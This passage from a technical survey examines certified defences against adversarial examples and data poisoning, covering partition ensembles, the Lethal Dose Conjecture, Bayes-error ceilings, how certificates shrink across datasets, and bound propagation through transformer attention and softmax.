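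*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) claims to narrow the gap between $\ell_2$ certificates and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Its defence, HyCAS, adds randomness inside a network whose layers have limited Lipschitz constants. On CIFAR-10, with noise of 0.5, HyCAS certifies 54.8% of images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, compared with 41.3% for ordinary randomized smoothing. This comparison is fair because both figures use the same norm. But an $\ell_2$ certificate needs a radius of 1.74 to cover an $\ell_\infty$ change of 8/255, and HyCAS certifies only 23.4% of images at 1.5 and 12.5% at 2.0. Higher certified $\ell_2$ accuracy and higher accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack don't show that the gap between them has narrowed.

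The proof in the main text also has a problem. It bounds the Lipschitz constant of each network block by 2, then applies the same bound to a whole stack of blocks. In general these constants multiply, so a stack of ten blocks could reach 1,024. Any certified radius that relies on the bound of 2 may therefore be too large, which would make the certified gap look smaller than it is.

### How much poison can any learner tolerate?

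Some of the gap would remain even with perfect certificates, because no defence can tolerate unlimited poison. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that the limit depends on how much clean data a task requires.

Take one test input and its most likely label. Let $n$ be the smallest number of clean training examples with which some plausible learner gives that label with a fixed probability, say 90%. (A plausible learner is one that actually learns from its data. A program that always answers "cat" doesn't count.) The conjecture is that, for any learner trained on $N$ examples, an attacker who makes on the order of

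$$\frac{N}{n}$$

insertions and deletions, on average, can push the probability of the right answer down to the level of a random guess. If 1,000 clean examples are enough and the training set has 50,000, the limit is on the order of 50 changes. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data.

Suppose two possible sources of training data call for different answers on the test input, and the total variation distance between them is $\delta$. Each example reveals little about which source is real, so a learner needs at least on the order of $1/\delta$ examples to tell. An attacker can make $N$ examples from one source look exactly like $N$ examples from the other by altering about $\delta N$ of them. Wang and colleagues prove both statements. With $\delta = 0.001$, the learner needs at least roughly 1,000 examples, and the attacker has to alter about 50 out of 50,000.

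They also check the rule in three families of tasks:

- In the first, the learner can already sort inputs into $k$ perfect clusters and only has to match clusters to class names. It needs on the order of $k$ examples, and altering about $1/k$ of the data defeats any learner.
- In the second, $m$ inputs have unrelated labels, so the learner can only memorise. The same rule holds with $m$ in place of $k$.
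- In the third, each class is a round Gaussian cloud. The amount of data needed and the tolerable share of poison depend on the number of classes and on how nearly the test input lies between the two closest centres.

Levine and Feizi's ensemble for the digits 1 and 7, which needed only one label per model, comes close to the first family.

Beyond these families the rule is a conjecture, and noisy labels seem to break it. Suppose every example has the same input and 51% are labelled "yes". A learner needs nearly 7,000 examples to identify the more common label with 95% confidence, so with a million examples, $N/n$ is about 150. But "yes" leads by about 20,000 labels, so an attacker has to flip about 10,000 to change the majority. The ratio between these two numbers grows without limit as the labels approach an even split, so no constant factor can account for it. The two proved statements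 and the result for Gaussian classes don't rule this out, because they give only a minimum for how much data a learner needs.

Where the conjecture does hold, partition ensembles come within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the base models use the most data-efficient learner. If the $N$ examples are split into about $N/n$ parts, each model has just enough data to be right most of the time. The correct class then leads by a fixed share of the votes, which gives a certificate proportional to $N/n$. The conjectured limit is also proportional to $N/n$, but the constant factor between them can be large, so an ensemble that withstands ten times its certificate would still fit the conjecture.

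The conjecture is also a reason to look for better learners instead of better ways to count votes. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues trained the base models with AutoAugment, a standard set of random image alterations. The models then needed about half as much data for the same accuracy, so the training set could be split into twice as many parts. The ensemble tolerated about twice as many poisoned examples at similar certified accuracy. On GTSRB, the tolerance more than tripled. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to the image alterations, but they also trained for three to five times as many passes, with a smaller batch and a lower learning rate.

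A second experiment supports the same explanation. Certificates for nearest-neighbour classifiers had appeared to beat DPA by a wide margin when low clean accuracy was acceptable. These classifiers compared images using hand-designed features describing edge directions. When the DPA models also used nearest neighbours with these features, the two defences had comparable certificates, which showed that the earlier advantage had come from the learner.

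The limit concerns an attacker with one target. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the limit overestimates how much an attacker can reduce overall accuracy, because the poison that changes one prediction may not change another. The paper also notes that the guarantee is asymptotic, so it describes how tolerance scales but doesn't give a number for a particular dataset.

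### Classes that lie too close together

Defences against evasion have their own limit if different classes contain very similar inputs. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, with class A below zero and class B above. A classifier can label every input correctly, but if an attacker can move inputs by 0.1, no classifier can be both correct and robust on more than 90% of them. Its answer has to change somewhere, and the attacker can move inputs within 0.1 of that point across it. If a gap of more than 0.2 separated the classes, this limit would disappear.

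Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, estimate this limit for real data. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve, given that some inputs could belong to more than one class:

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - \max_k p(k \mid x)\right].$$

Even the best possible classifier makes some errors, because some inputs are ambiguous, such as a photograph that might show either a cat or the back of a dog. The rate of these unavoidable errors is called the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun argue that training for robustness amounts to training on a blurred version of the data, in which each input shares its label with its neighbours. They prove that blurring can't reduce the Bayes error and usually increases it.

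The argument that robust training has exactly this blurred target is less convincing, because blurring averages over nearby changes, while robustness depends on the worst one. A valid limit requires only the weaker claim that a prediction that stays correct under every allowed change also stays correct under a random one. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed the best possible accuracy on randomly shifted inputs. In the example, this gives a limit of 97.5%, which is valid but well above the true 90%.

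By a further theorem, no classifier can be robust at an input whose label is uncertain. The theorem uses a strict definition of robustness, under which the prediction must agree with every label the input could have, so even a photograph with a 99% probability of being a cat counts as a complete failure. Ordinary certified accuracy compares the prediction only with the label in the test set, so it can exceed this limit, as Zhang and Sun acknowledge. They derive a second limit for the usual definition.

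For CIFAR-10, the estimated ceiling is 67.49%, compared with a best certified result of 62.84% in 2023. The 62.84% figure matches results for $\ell_\infty$ changes of 2/255, so the ceiling presumably applies to changes of that size. De Palma's best network has since reached 64.43%, which would leave only about 3 points to gain.

The 67.49% ceiling is probably too low. Applying the theory to images requires the probability of each class at every point of a 3,072-dimensional space. Zhang and Sun estimate it from the available images by kernel density estimation, which spreads each known example over its surroundings, and the result depends heavily on how far it spreads them. De Palma's adversarially trained network for 2/255 kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack. If the ceiling were right, AutoAttack must have missed a successful change on nearly 6% of test images. It may have missed some,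 but an error in the estimated ceiling is the simpler explanation. The theory proves that overlapping classes limit robustness, but how much they limit it on CIFAR-10 remains uncertain.

The limit on accuracy is less severe when the guarantee is weaker. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) studies predictions that must hold under most random changes to an input instead of all changes. Overlap between classes still limits accuracy, but only through inputs in a much smaller neighbourhood.

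### Certified and wrong

Even an exact certificate shows only that a prediction stays the same within the certified radius. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this makes certificates less useful for security than their name suggests. Papers often describe the certified radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. This is right only if the prediction is correct, which researchers can check on a labelled test set but users can't check in practice.

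Suppose an attacker moves a picture of a cat by an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.5, and the model classifies the result as a dog. If the nearest input with a different class is 0.6 away, the altered picture can have a sound certificate of almost 0.6 for the wrong answer. A user therefore can't tell from a certificate whether an input has been attacked. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who sees the radius learns where not to search, so they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. They also warn that a "guarantee" may lead organisations to neglect other precautions.

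A good reply to the central argument is that distance is the same in both directions. If the received input has a certified radius of 0.6 and the attacker moved it by at most 0.5, the original lies inside the certified ball and gets the same answer. If that answer is wrong, the model would have been wrong without the attack. An attack that changes the answer must have moved the input at least as far as the certified radius of the resulting input, as in the cat example.

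A user who knows that the attacker's limit is 0.5 can reject every input with a smaller certified radius, so that no attack within that limit can change an accepted answer. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant if the attacker's limit is known and lies within the certified radius. Their objection still applies when the limit is unknown, or when the attacker uses a change outside the threat model, such as rotating the picture.

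Checking received inputs also takes more robustness than certified accuracy suggests, because an attack can reduce the radius that a user sees. With randomized smoothing and exact vote shares, moving an input by 0.25 lowers its radius by at most 0.25, so a clean input needs a radius of 0.5 to be sure of keeping 0.25 after the attack. In the comparison by Dhar and colleagues, ordinary smoothing with noise of 0.5 certified 54.1% of CIFAR-10 images at 0.25 and 41.3% at 0.5. All of the 54.1% keep their correct answers under an attack of 0.25, but the user can be sure of recognising only the 41.3% as safe.

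The reply also works for poisoned datasets if the threat model is symmetric. Wang and Feizi state DPA's certificate in terms of the insertions and deletions that separate two training sets, and an insertion in one direction is a deletion in the other. If the certificate computed from the received data covers 8 changes and the attacker made at most 5, the clean data would have produced the same prediction. A certificate that covers only insertions doesn't support this conclusion, because getting back to the clean data requires deleting the attacker's examples.

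For backdoors, Wang and Feizi also assume that the trigger has no effect unless the attacker has poisoned the training data. They need this assumption because their certificate, like RAB's, covers only the effect of the poisoned training data, and the trigger could still change the model's answer by itself.

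## Why do certificates shrink from one dataset to another?

An evasion certificate is a proof about one trained network and one input, while a poisoning certificate is about one training set, one training procedure and one input. Training on different data produces a different model, and the old proof does not apply to it. The exception is that a poisoning certificate still holds if the training set changes by no more than the certified amount. If a certificate covers nine insertions or deletions and the owner adds five training images, the retrained model gives the same answer for that input, and the answer is still certified against four more changes.

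A designer can reuse DPA, the voting ensemble trained on disjoint parts of the data, because its theorem holds for any dataset. The hash function that Wang and Feizi recommend for assigning examples to parts also works on any dataset. It multiplies each value in an example by a random weight and adds the results modulo a large prime. They calculate a chance of about $10^{-17}$ that any two of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images get the same hash value. Certificates on new data are therefore always sound, but they may be too small to be useful.

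### Digits, photographs and traffic signs

In 2020, Levine and Feizi ran DPA on MNIST (60,000 training images), CIFAR-10 (50,000) and the German traffic sign dataset GTSRB (39,209). The median certificate sizes include both insertions and deletions of training images.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part (about) | Accuracy of one model (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Median certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
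| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97 | 95.85 | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54 | 93.36 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39 | 70.16 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17 | 55.65 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20 | 44.52 | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.94 | 89.20 | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.64 | 55.90 | 4 |

The best median falls from 509 on MNIST to 9 on CIFAR-10, although the two datasets are almost the same size and both have ten classes. GTSRB has 43 classes and fewer images than CIFAR-10, yet its best median is twice as high. Levine and Feizi point out that the difference is even larger relative to class size. Twenty changes are about 2% of an average GTSRB class, while nine changes are about 0.2% of a CIFAR-10 class.

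Later methods have improved the CIFAR-10 result somewhat but have not changed the order of the datasets. In 2023, Rezaei and colleagues tested their boosted ensemble, which uses a run-off, on the same three datasets. With 16 networks per part, its median is between 400 and 499 on MNIST (1,200 parts), between 10 and 14 on CIFAR-10 (50 parts), and 20 or 21 on GTSRB (50 parts). Using 32 networks per part raises the CIFAR-10 median to 18 or 19, but this is the result that did not fit the neighbouring results. The GTSRB median had little room to rise, because 50 votes can certify at most 25 changes.

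Newer work also tends to stay with these datasets. Rose and Oprea evaluated their 2026 framework on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a two-class subset of each.

### Dataset size divided by what a model needs

The difference comes from the accuracy of the individual models, as two rows of the table show. With 1,200 parts on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10, each model learns from about 50 images, or five per class. The models then recognise 77% of the handwritten digits in MNIST but only 23% of the photographs in CIFAR-10. Guessing would get 10% on either dataset.

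Suppose a model needs $n$ examples to reach an acceptable accuracy and the training set has $N$. The designer can then make about $N/n$ parts. A vote count certifies at most half as many changes as there are parts, so the certificate can't exceed about

$$\frac{N}{2n}.$$

Wang and Feizi call $N/n$ the data-to-complexity ratio and propose it as a practical estimate of how many parts a dataset allows. The Lethal Dose Conjecture applies the same ratio to a single test input, whereas here it describes a whole task at a chosen accuracy. The difference matters because inputs vary in difficulty. Wang and colleagues expect a handwritten 1 to tolerate more poison than a 6, 8 or 9, which look more alike and so take more examples to tell apart.

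With $n = 50$ on MNIST, the formula gives a limit of 600, and the measured median is 448. With $n = 1{,}000$ on CIFAR-10, the limit is 25 and the median is 9. The CIFAR-10 median is further below its limit because models that are right only 56% of the time agree less often. A median of 9 out of 50 parts means the winning class typically leads by a little over a third of the votes. If the lead stayed at that share with more data of the same kind, matching the 448 changes on MNIST would take about 2,500 parts of 1,000 images each, or 2.5 million images, which is 50 times the size of CIFAR-10.

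Sosnin and colleagues warned in 2024 that aggregation defences may need thousands of times more data than a single classifier. How much more depends on how many changes the certificate must cover, since covering $r$ changes requires splitting the training data into at least $2r$ parts.

More parts can also make the certificate smaller, as they did on CIFAR-10, because the models become too inaccurate to agree. On GTSRB, the drop was abrupt. Halving the images per part, from about 18 per class to 9, cut a single model's accuracy from 74% to 36% and the median certificate from 20 to 4.

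### A million images, three parts

ImageNet has over 20 times as many training images as MNIST, so it might seem easy to divide. Wang and Feizi tried dividing a version reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, which they also used for their backdoor attack. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's first choice is correct, and top-100 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among its first 100 choices out of 1,000.

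| Parts | Top-1 accuracy of one model (%) | Top-1 accuracy of the vote (%) | Top-100 accuracy of the vote (%) | Largest possible certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.53 | 52.53 | 97.03 | 0 |
| 3 | 32.88 | 35.92 | 92.70 | 1 |
| 4 | 24.02 | 32.06 | 91.95 | 2 |
| 7 | 18.56 | 25.96 | 88.72 | 3 |
| 9 | 15.40 | 23.57 | 86.85 | 4 |
| 16 | 10.93 | 18.29 | 83.17 | 8 |

Splitting the training data into three parts lowers accuracy by nearly 17 points, and the vote can then certify against at most one insertion or deletion. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, so even a unanimous vote can't certify against it.

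The networks also became narrower as the number of parts grew, to save computation, but this explains little of the loss. A single network of the width used for four parts scored 50.72% when trained on all the images and 24.02% when trained on a quarter of them. Some of that drop may reflect shorter training, because every model made 20 passes through its own data, so a model with a quarter of the images took a quarter of the training steps.

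Computation was not the obstacle, since training all 16 smaller networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the baseline on one GPU. The ensemble was slower at classifying the 50,000 validation images, taking 78 to 119 seconds instead of about 14.

Wang and Feizi use top-100 accuracy as a stand-in for accuracy on an easier, coarser task. It falls by only 4 points when the training data is split into three parts and by 14 with sixteen, and they take this as a sign that partitioning could work on large datasets with broad categories. This is plausible, but a list of 100 possible answers is a poor substitute for a real task with a few broad classes, and DPA's theorem certifies only a single winning class. A designer can test a real task by training one model on a small fraction of the data, as Wang and Feizi suggest, because the vote was only moderately more accurate than the individual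 models wherever its accuracy was high. With sixteen parts, training that model takes about 0.2 hours.

### Features from unlabelled images

The dataset alone doesn't determine how many examples a model needs. Levine and Feizi's semi-supervised version of DPA reduces that number by giving every model the same features, learned from all the images without their labels. Each model then only has to learn which label goes with a group of images that the features already place close together, instead of learning what a horse looks like from five photographs.

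| Dataset | Labels per model (about) | One model, ordinary DPA (%) | One model, shared features (%) | Median, ordinary DPA | Median, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 76.97 | 80.77 | 448 changes | 485 flips |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 23.20 | 75.83 | none | 392 flips |
| GTSRB | 392 | 35.64 | 94.96 | 4 changes | 50 flips |

Learned features hardly matter for MNIST, where 50 labelled images were already enough, but on CIFAR-10 they more than triple the accuracy of each model. With them, the ratio of the best median on MNIST to the best median on CIFAR-10 falls from 57 (509 against 9) to 1.6 (645 against 392). GTSRB reaches 176 label flips with 400 parts, where each model sees about two labelled images per class. The smoothed linear classifier of Rosenfeld and colleagues also uses learned features, and MNIST has at most a small lead there, with a median below 200 label flips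 against 175 on CIFAR-10.

The certificate of 392 changes requires the defender to trust every unlabelled image, because it covers only label flips. Ordinary DPA's 9 changes can be of any kind, including new images. An attacker who alters or inserts one image can change the shared features and with them all 1,000 models, so the argument that one poisoned example affects only one vote no longer applies. An inserted image would also shift the sorted order that the semi-supervised version uses to assign examples to parts. Trusting the images is reasonable if a company collects them itself and pays outsiders to label them. But Rezaei and colleagues motivate their work with datasets gathered by crawling the web, where the attacker may have supplied the images too.

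Sosnin and colleagues made MNIST easier in a comparable way when they extended Abstract Gradient Training to all ten digits. They used principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data with fewer numbers, to reduce each image from 784 values to 32. The bounds then took a few seconds to compute, compared with about 20 hours to train 3,000 models for DPA. For small numbers of flips, the bounds could certify more than Rosenfeld and colleagues' method. The summary depends only on the images, so label flips can't affect this step, but it would need a separate argument if the attacker could change the images.

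### Larger images, smaller attacks

Evasion certificates shrink too, but published figures show only part of the change because researchers choose a different attack size for each dataset. Kaulen and colleagues trained the same seven-layer convolutional network on three datasets, including Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 500 training images per class. These are the highest certified accuracies they list, with the clean accuracy of the same network.

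| Dataset | Values per image | Largest change to each value | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 76.5/255 | 98.52 | 94.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2/255 | 79.87 | 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 50.98 | 35.35 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12,288 | 1/255 | 39.75 | 30.67 |

Certified accuracy falls by 63 points from MNIST to Tiny ImageNet, even though the perturbations allowed on Tiny ImageNet are about 77 times smaller. Most of the loss on Tiny ImageNet occurs without an attack, since the network misclassifies 60% of clean images and the certificate fails on only another 9%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the network misclassifies 20% of clean images and the certificate fails on another 15%. These clean errors are only partly due to the difficulty of the task, because certified training itself lowers clean accuracy.

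MNIST's classes are unusually far apart. Most pixels in a digit are close to black or white, and a change of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 leaves them on the same side of mid-grey, so rounding each pixel to black or white would remove almost the whole attack. Photographs lack this gap between pixel values, and their classes differ in textures and shades that a small change to every pixel can alter. A network for Tiny ImageNet must also score the correct class above 199 others instead of nine.

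Input dimension also plays a part. If a neuron computes a weighted sum of $d$ pixel values and the attacker can change each by $\epsilon$, the sum can move by

$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|.$$

An attacker who can change each of an image's $d$ input values by up to $\epsilon$ can shift a weighted sum of them by about $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. This assumes weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$, which keep the sum on a similar scale for images of any size. For the same $\epsilon$, the shift doubles from MNIST to CIFAR-10 and doubles again for Tiny ImageNet. Interval bounds are exact for a single weighted sum, so the attacker can achieve this larger shift. The bounds become loose at later layers, where they ignore how neurons' values vary together. The growth affects the first layer of a convolutional network less, because each neuron there reads a small patch whose size doesn't depend on the size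 of the image.

### Settings that suit one dataset

Some of the shrinkage in earlier papers came from poor tuning, evidently because designers had spent more effort on the datasets where their methods already worked. On MNIST, Kaulen and colleagues could hardly improve on published results, and they suspect that interval-based training has reached its limit there. On Tiny ImageNet, however, retuning raised SABR's certified accuracy from 20.96% to 28.86% and its clean accuracy from 30.58% to 40.61%. It also raised MTL-IBP's certified accuracy from 27.73% to 30.67%.

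The best settings also differ between datasets and attack sizes. SABR did better on CIFAR-10 when the attack size used in training rose to its full value over more passes through the data, and on Tiny ImageNet when it rose over fewer. CROWN-IBP, which can mix linear bounds with plain intervals, needed a substantial share of linear bounds at the end of training for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and almost none at 8/255. Copying settings from one dataset to another can therefore make a method seem to transfer poorly. Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings on the test set, so their figures are somewhat too high, but tuning still explains only a fraction of the difference between CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

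### Smoothing and the choice of unit

Why certificates from randomized smoothing shrink depends on how one measures the attack. *CEAR* (2026) certifies ensembles of smoothed networks and finds that certified accuracy falls faster beyond MNIST as the $\ell_2$ radius grows. The paper attributes this to more input dimensions and more complex images. On the hardest of its datasets, certified accuracy with noise of 0.125 fell from 48% at radius zero to 20% at 0.4. A geometric median of the networks' outputs worked best on MNIST at small radii, but a weighted average did better on the hardest dataset.

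However, certified accuracy at a fixed $\ell_2$ radius doesn't fall sharply from CIFAR-10 to full-size ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and 49 times as many pixel values per image. At a radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images, while ordinary smoothing certified about 41% of CIFAR-10 images in the comparisons described earlier. The networks differ, so the 8-point gap means little.

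Larger pictures tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of 7 by 7 pixels shrinks a 224-pixel-wide ImageNet picture to 32 pixels wide, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and divides the standard deviation of the noise by seven. A network can do something similar internally and still recognise the object. But an equally visible attack also has a larger L2 norm in the larger picture. A radius of 0.5 covers a change of 2.3 levels out of 255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image, but only a third of a level on ImageNet.

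If the attacker may change only a few pixels, by any amount, the size of the certificate depends heavily on the type of noise. Levine and Feizi report that on ImageNet, an earlier method that replaced random pixels with other values certified the median image against one changed pixel. Their own method blanks the pixels out instead, which marks them as pixels to ignore, and this raised the median to 16.

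### Did interval training fail on CIFAR-10?

Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) conclude in *Veriphi* that interval training works on simple datasets and fails on complex ones. They trained small fully connected networks, with 191,000 parameters for MNIST and a similar number for CIFAR-10, and tried to verify 512 test images at each attack size. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.08, the verifier succeeded on 78% of images after interval training and 65% after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.008, the figures were 0% and 58%.

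The stronger published results contradict the second half of this claim. For changes of 2/255, which is almost exactly 0.008, Kaulen and colleagues certified 55.99% of CIFAR-10 images with plain interval training, and methods that combine intervals with attacks certified over 64%.

The set-up in *Veriphi* also favoured adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training used changes of 8/255, four times the size used for interval training, and the interval loss never had more than half the weight. Each neuron in the first layer of a fully connected network takes every pixel as input, so the growth with $\sqrt{d}$ applies in full.

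Some of the reported numbers can't be right as they stand. For the interval-trained MNIST network, verified accuracy rises from 18% at an attack size of 0.01 to 78% at 0.08. A proof that covers changes of up to 0.08 also covers changes of up to 0.01, so one network's verified accuracy can't rise with attack size, apart from sampling error of a few points. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network has a verified accuracy of 94% at the smallest attack size, so its clean accuracy would have to be at least that high. De Palma's convolutional network, adversarially trained for the same attack size, had a clean accuracy of 78%. The percentages may count only images that the network already classified correctly, but Deshmukh and colleagues don't report the clean accuracies needed to check this.

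The study is stronger evidence that one recipe can fail on a new dataset than that intervals must fail. Deshmukh and colleagues note that CIFAR-10 differs from MNIST in both the number of pixel values and the complexity of the pictures, so their comparison can't separate the effects of the two. They suggest a test on Fashion-MNIST, whose pictures of clothing are more complex than digits but have the same number of pixel values (784).

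## How far does a certificate depend on the backbone network?

A certificate can fail to carry over to a new backbone, the main network inside a classifier, because the proof no longer applies or because the certificate shrinks. Bound propagation, Lipschitz limits and methods that follow training step by step use the network's structure in the proof, so a new type of layer needs new mathematics. The proofs for randomized smoothing and partition ensembles hold for any network, but the size of the certificate depends on how well the network classifies noisy inputs (for smoothing) or learns from little data (for partition ensembles).

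### A bound for every operation

To certify a network by bound propagation, one must first derive lower and upper bounds for every operation in it. Convolution and average pooling are easy because they are linear, as is batch normalisation once training has fixed its constants. ReLU needs the two lines described earlier, and a curved function such as the sigmoid needs one line above its graph and one below.

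A larger network can be harder to certify even when all its operations are familiar. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the seven-layer CNN-7 and a wider version of it, both trained with MTL-IBP. The verifier, which combines α-CROWN and β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds per image.

| Dataset and size of change | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Undecided at the time limit (%) |
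|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the wider network is more accurate on clean images, but its certified accuracy is 6 points lower. It may well still be the more robust of the two. Depending on how many of the undecided images are robust, the true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the ordinary network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one.

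### Multiplying one unknown by another

Transformers, the networks behind most language models and many image classifiers, contain an operation that is much harder to bound. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. Self-attention then combines them as

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

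where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^\top$ gives every pair of tokens a score. Softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output for that token is the average of all the values with those weights.

In an ordinary layer, a fixed weight multiplies an unknown input. In attention, queries multiply keys, and the attacker can influence both. Suppose a query entry $q$ lies between $q_L$ and $q_U$, and a key entry $k$ between $k_L$ and $k_U$. Neither $q - q_L$ nor $k - k_L$ can be negative, so their product can't be either, and multiplying it out gives a lower bound on $qk$. The upper ends give another:

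$$qk \ge k_L q + q_L k - q_L k_L, \qquad qk \ge k_U q + q_U k - q_U k_U.$$

Each right-hand side is a plane, which a CROWN-style verifier can propagate backwards through the network. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) point out in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* that the leading earlier method always used the first plane. Suppose $q$ and $k$ both equal an unknown $x$ between −1 and 1. Their product $x^2$ is never negative, but the first plane becomes $-2x - 1$, which falls to −3 at $x = 1$. The second becomes $2x - 1$, which falls to −3 at $x = -1$.

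The larger of the two planes is a better bound at every point, but it has a crease, so it isn't a plane. Keeping both for every product would make the number of cases grow exponentially. The solution of Liu and colleagues uses the fact that the larger of $a$ and $b$ equals $a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a)$. A verifier already has a lower line for ReLU, with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and inserting it gives

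$$(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\, b,$$

a mixture of the two planes. In the example, an equal mixture is the constant −1, much closer to the true minimum of 0. One version of the method picks a plane by a simple rule, and a slower version adjusts the slopes by gradient steps until it can certify the prediction or runs out of attempts.

They tested both on ten models that classify the sentiment of a text, including TinyBERT, a compressed language model, with 140 verification tasks for each. The new bounds were tighter on most tasks. The attacker in these tests moves the vectors that represent selected words, so a certificate covers replacing a word with a synonym only if the synonym's vector lies within the certified distance.

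### The best possible bound on softmax

After bounding the scores, the verifier has to bound the softmax weights. Take two tokens with scores between −1 and 1. The second token's weight is

$$\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}}.$$

Interval arithmetic divides the smallest numerator by the largest denominator and gets 0.07, but reaching that value would require $s_2$ to be −1 in the numerator and 1 in the denominator at the same time. The true minimum is 0.12, at $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = -1$.

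Later layers determine a coefficient $c_j$ for each token $j$, which is how much each unit of attention on that token adds to the margin. The verifier has a range for each attention score and must find the smallest possible softmax-weighted average of these coefficients. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) finds this minimum exactly for any number of tokens. If all scores but one are fixed, increasing that score moves the average in only one direction, so the minimum occurs with every score at one end of its range. With $K$ tokens there are $2^K$ such combinations, but the worst case always has the tokens with the smallest coefficients at the top of their score ranges and the rest at the bottom. After sorting the coefficients, the verifier only has to check $K + 1$ places to divide the list.

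No method can prove a tighter bound from separate score ranges and fixed coefficients. The remaining looseness comes from treating the score ranges separately. If the two scores in the example always rise and fall together, the second weight is 0.5 whatever the attacker does, but the exact bound for separate ranges is 0.12. The verifier also ignores the fact that the values the weights multiply depend on the same input.

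Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested the exact softmax bound on small attention models that tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, with changes of up to 0.03. When the models split each image into 16 tokens, the bound certified 77.8% of the correctly classified images, compared with 20.3% without it. For models with 49 tokens, the share was 92.5% instead of 46.5%. With all ten digits and 16 tokens, the share certified against changes of 0.02 rose from 3.3% to only 12.9%. Kaulen and colleagues certified 94% of MNIST images against changes 15 times as large, but they used a convolutional network trained to be certifiable.

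Longer inputs were harder to certify. In a test on synthetic attention problems with changes of 0.02, the certified share fell from 18% with four tokens to 0.7% with 16 and zero with 32 or more. This was mostly because problems with more tokens left much less margin to certify, not because the bounds were looser. The average margin left after the best attack shrank from 0.25 with four tokens to 0.01 with 128, while the average gap between that margin and the certified one grew only from 0.46 to 0.54.

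### How large are the verified transformers?

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a benchmark of vision transformers that are relatively shallow and narrow because full-size ones are too difficult to verify. The two networks in the competition's 2026 edition have two and three layers, three attention heads (separate copies of the attention operation) and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. They classify about 60% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the allowed change is 1/255, half the smallest size in the usual CIFAR-10 tests.

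The same competition includes VGG16, a convolutional network with 138 million parameters, but parameter count alone is a poor guide to a task's difficulty. Some of the VGG16 tasks let the attacker change only one pixel. Another benchmark has image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters, some containing a vision transformer, but only five input numbers can vary.

The transformer benchmark also uses batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation, the standard choice in transformers. Layer normalisation divides each token's features by their standard deviation, which the attacker can influence, so a certificate has to bound a division by an unknown quantity. The position of layer normalisation also affects the bounds. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) carries bounds through BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and through blocks of the size used in GPT-2. It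 represents the possible inputs by a type of set that can store products exactly, so the products of queries and keys add no error in BERT-tiny, where normalisation comes after attention. In GPT-2, normalisation comes before attention and its error enters every product. These bounds certify explanations of what parts of the network do, but they don't yet show that anyone can certify the predictions of a model of that size.

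### Networks with a built-in limit

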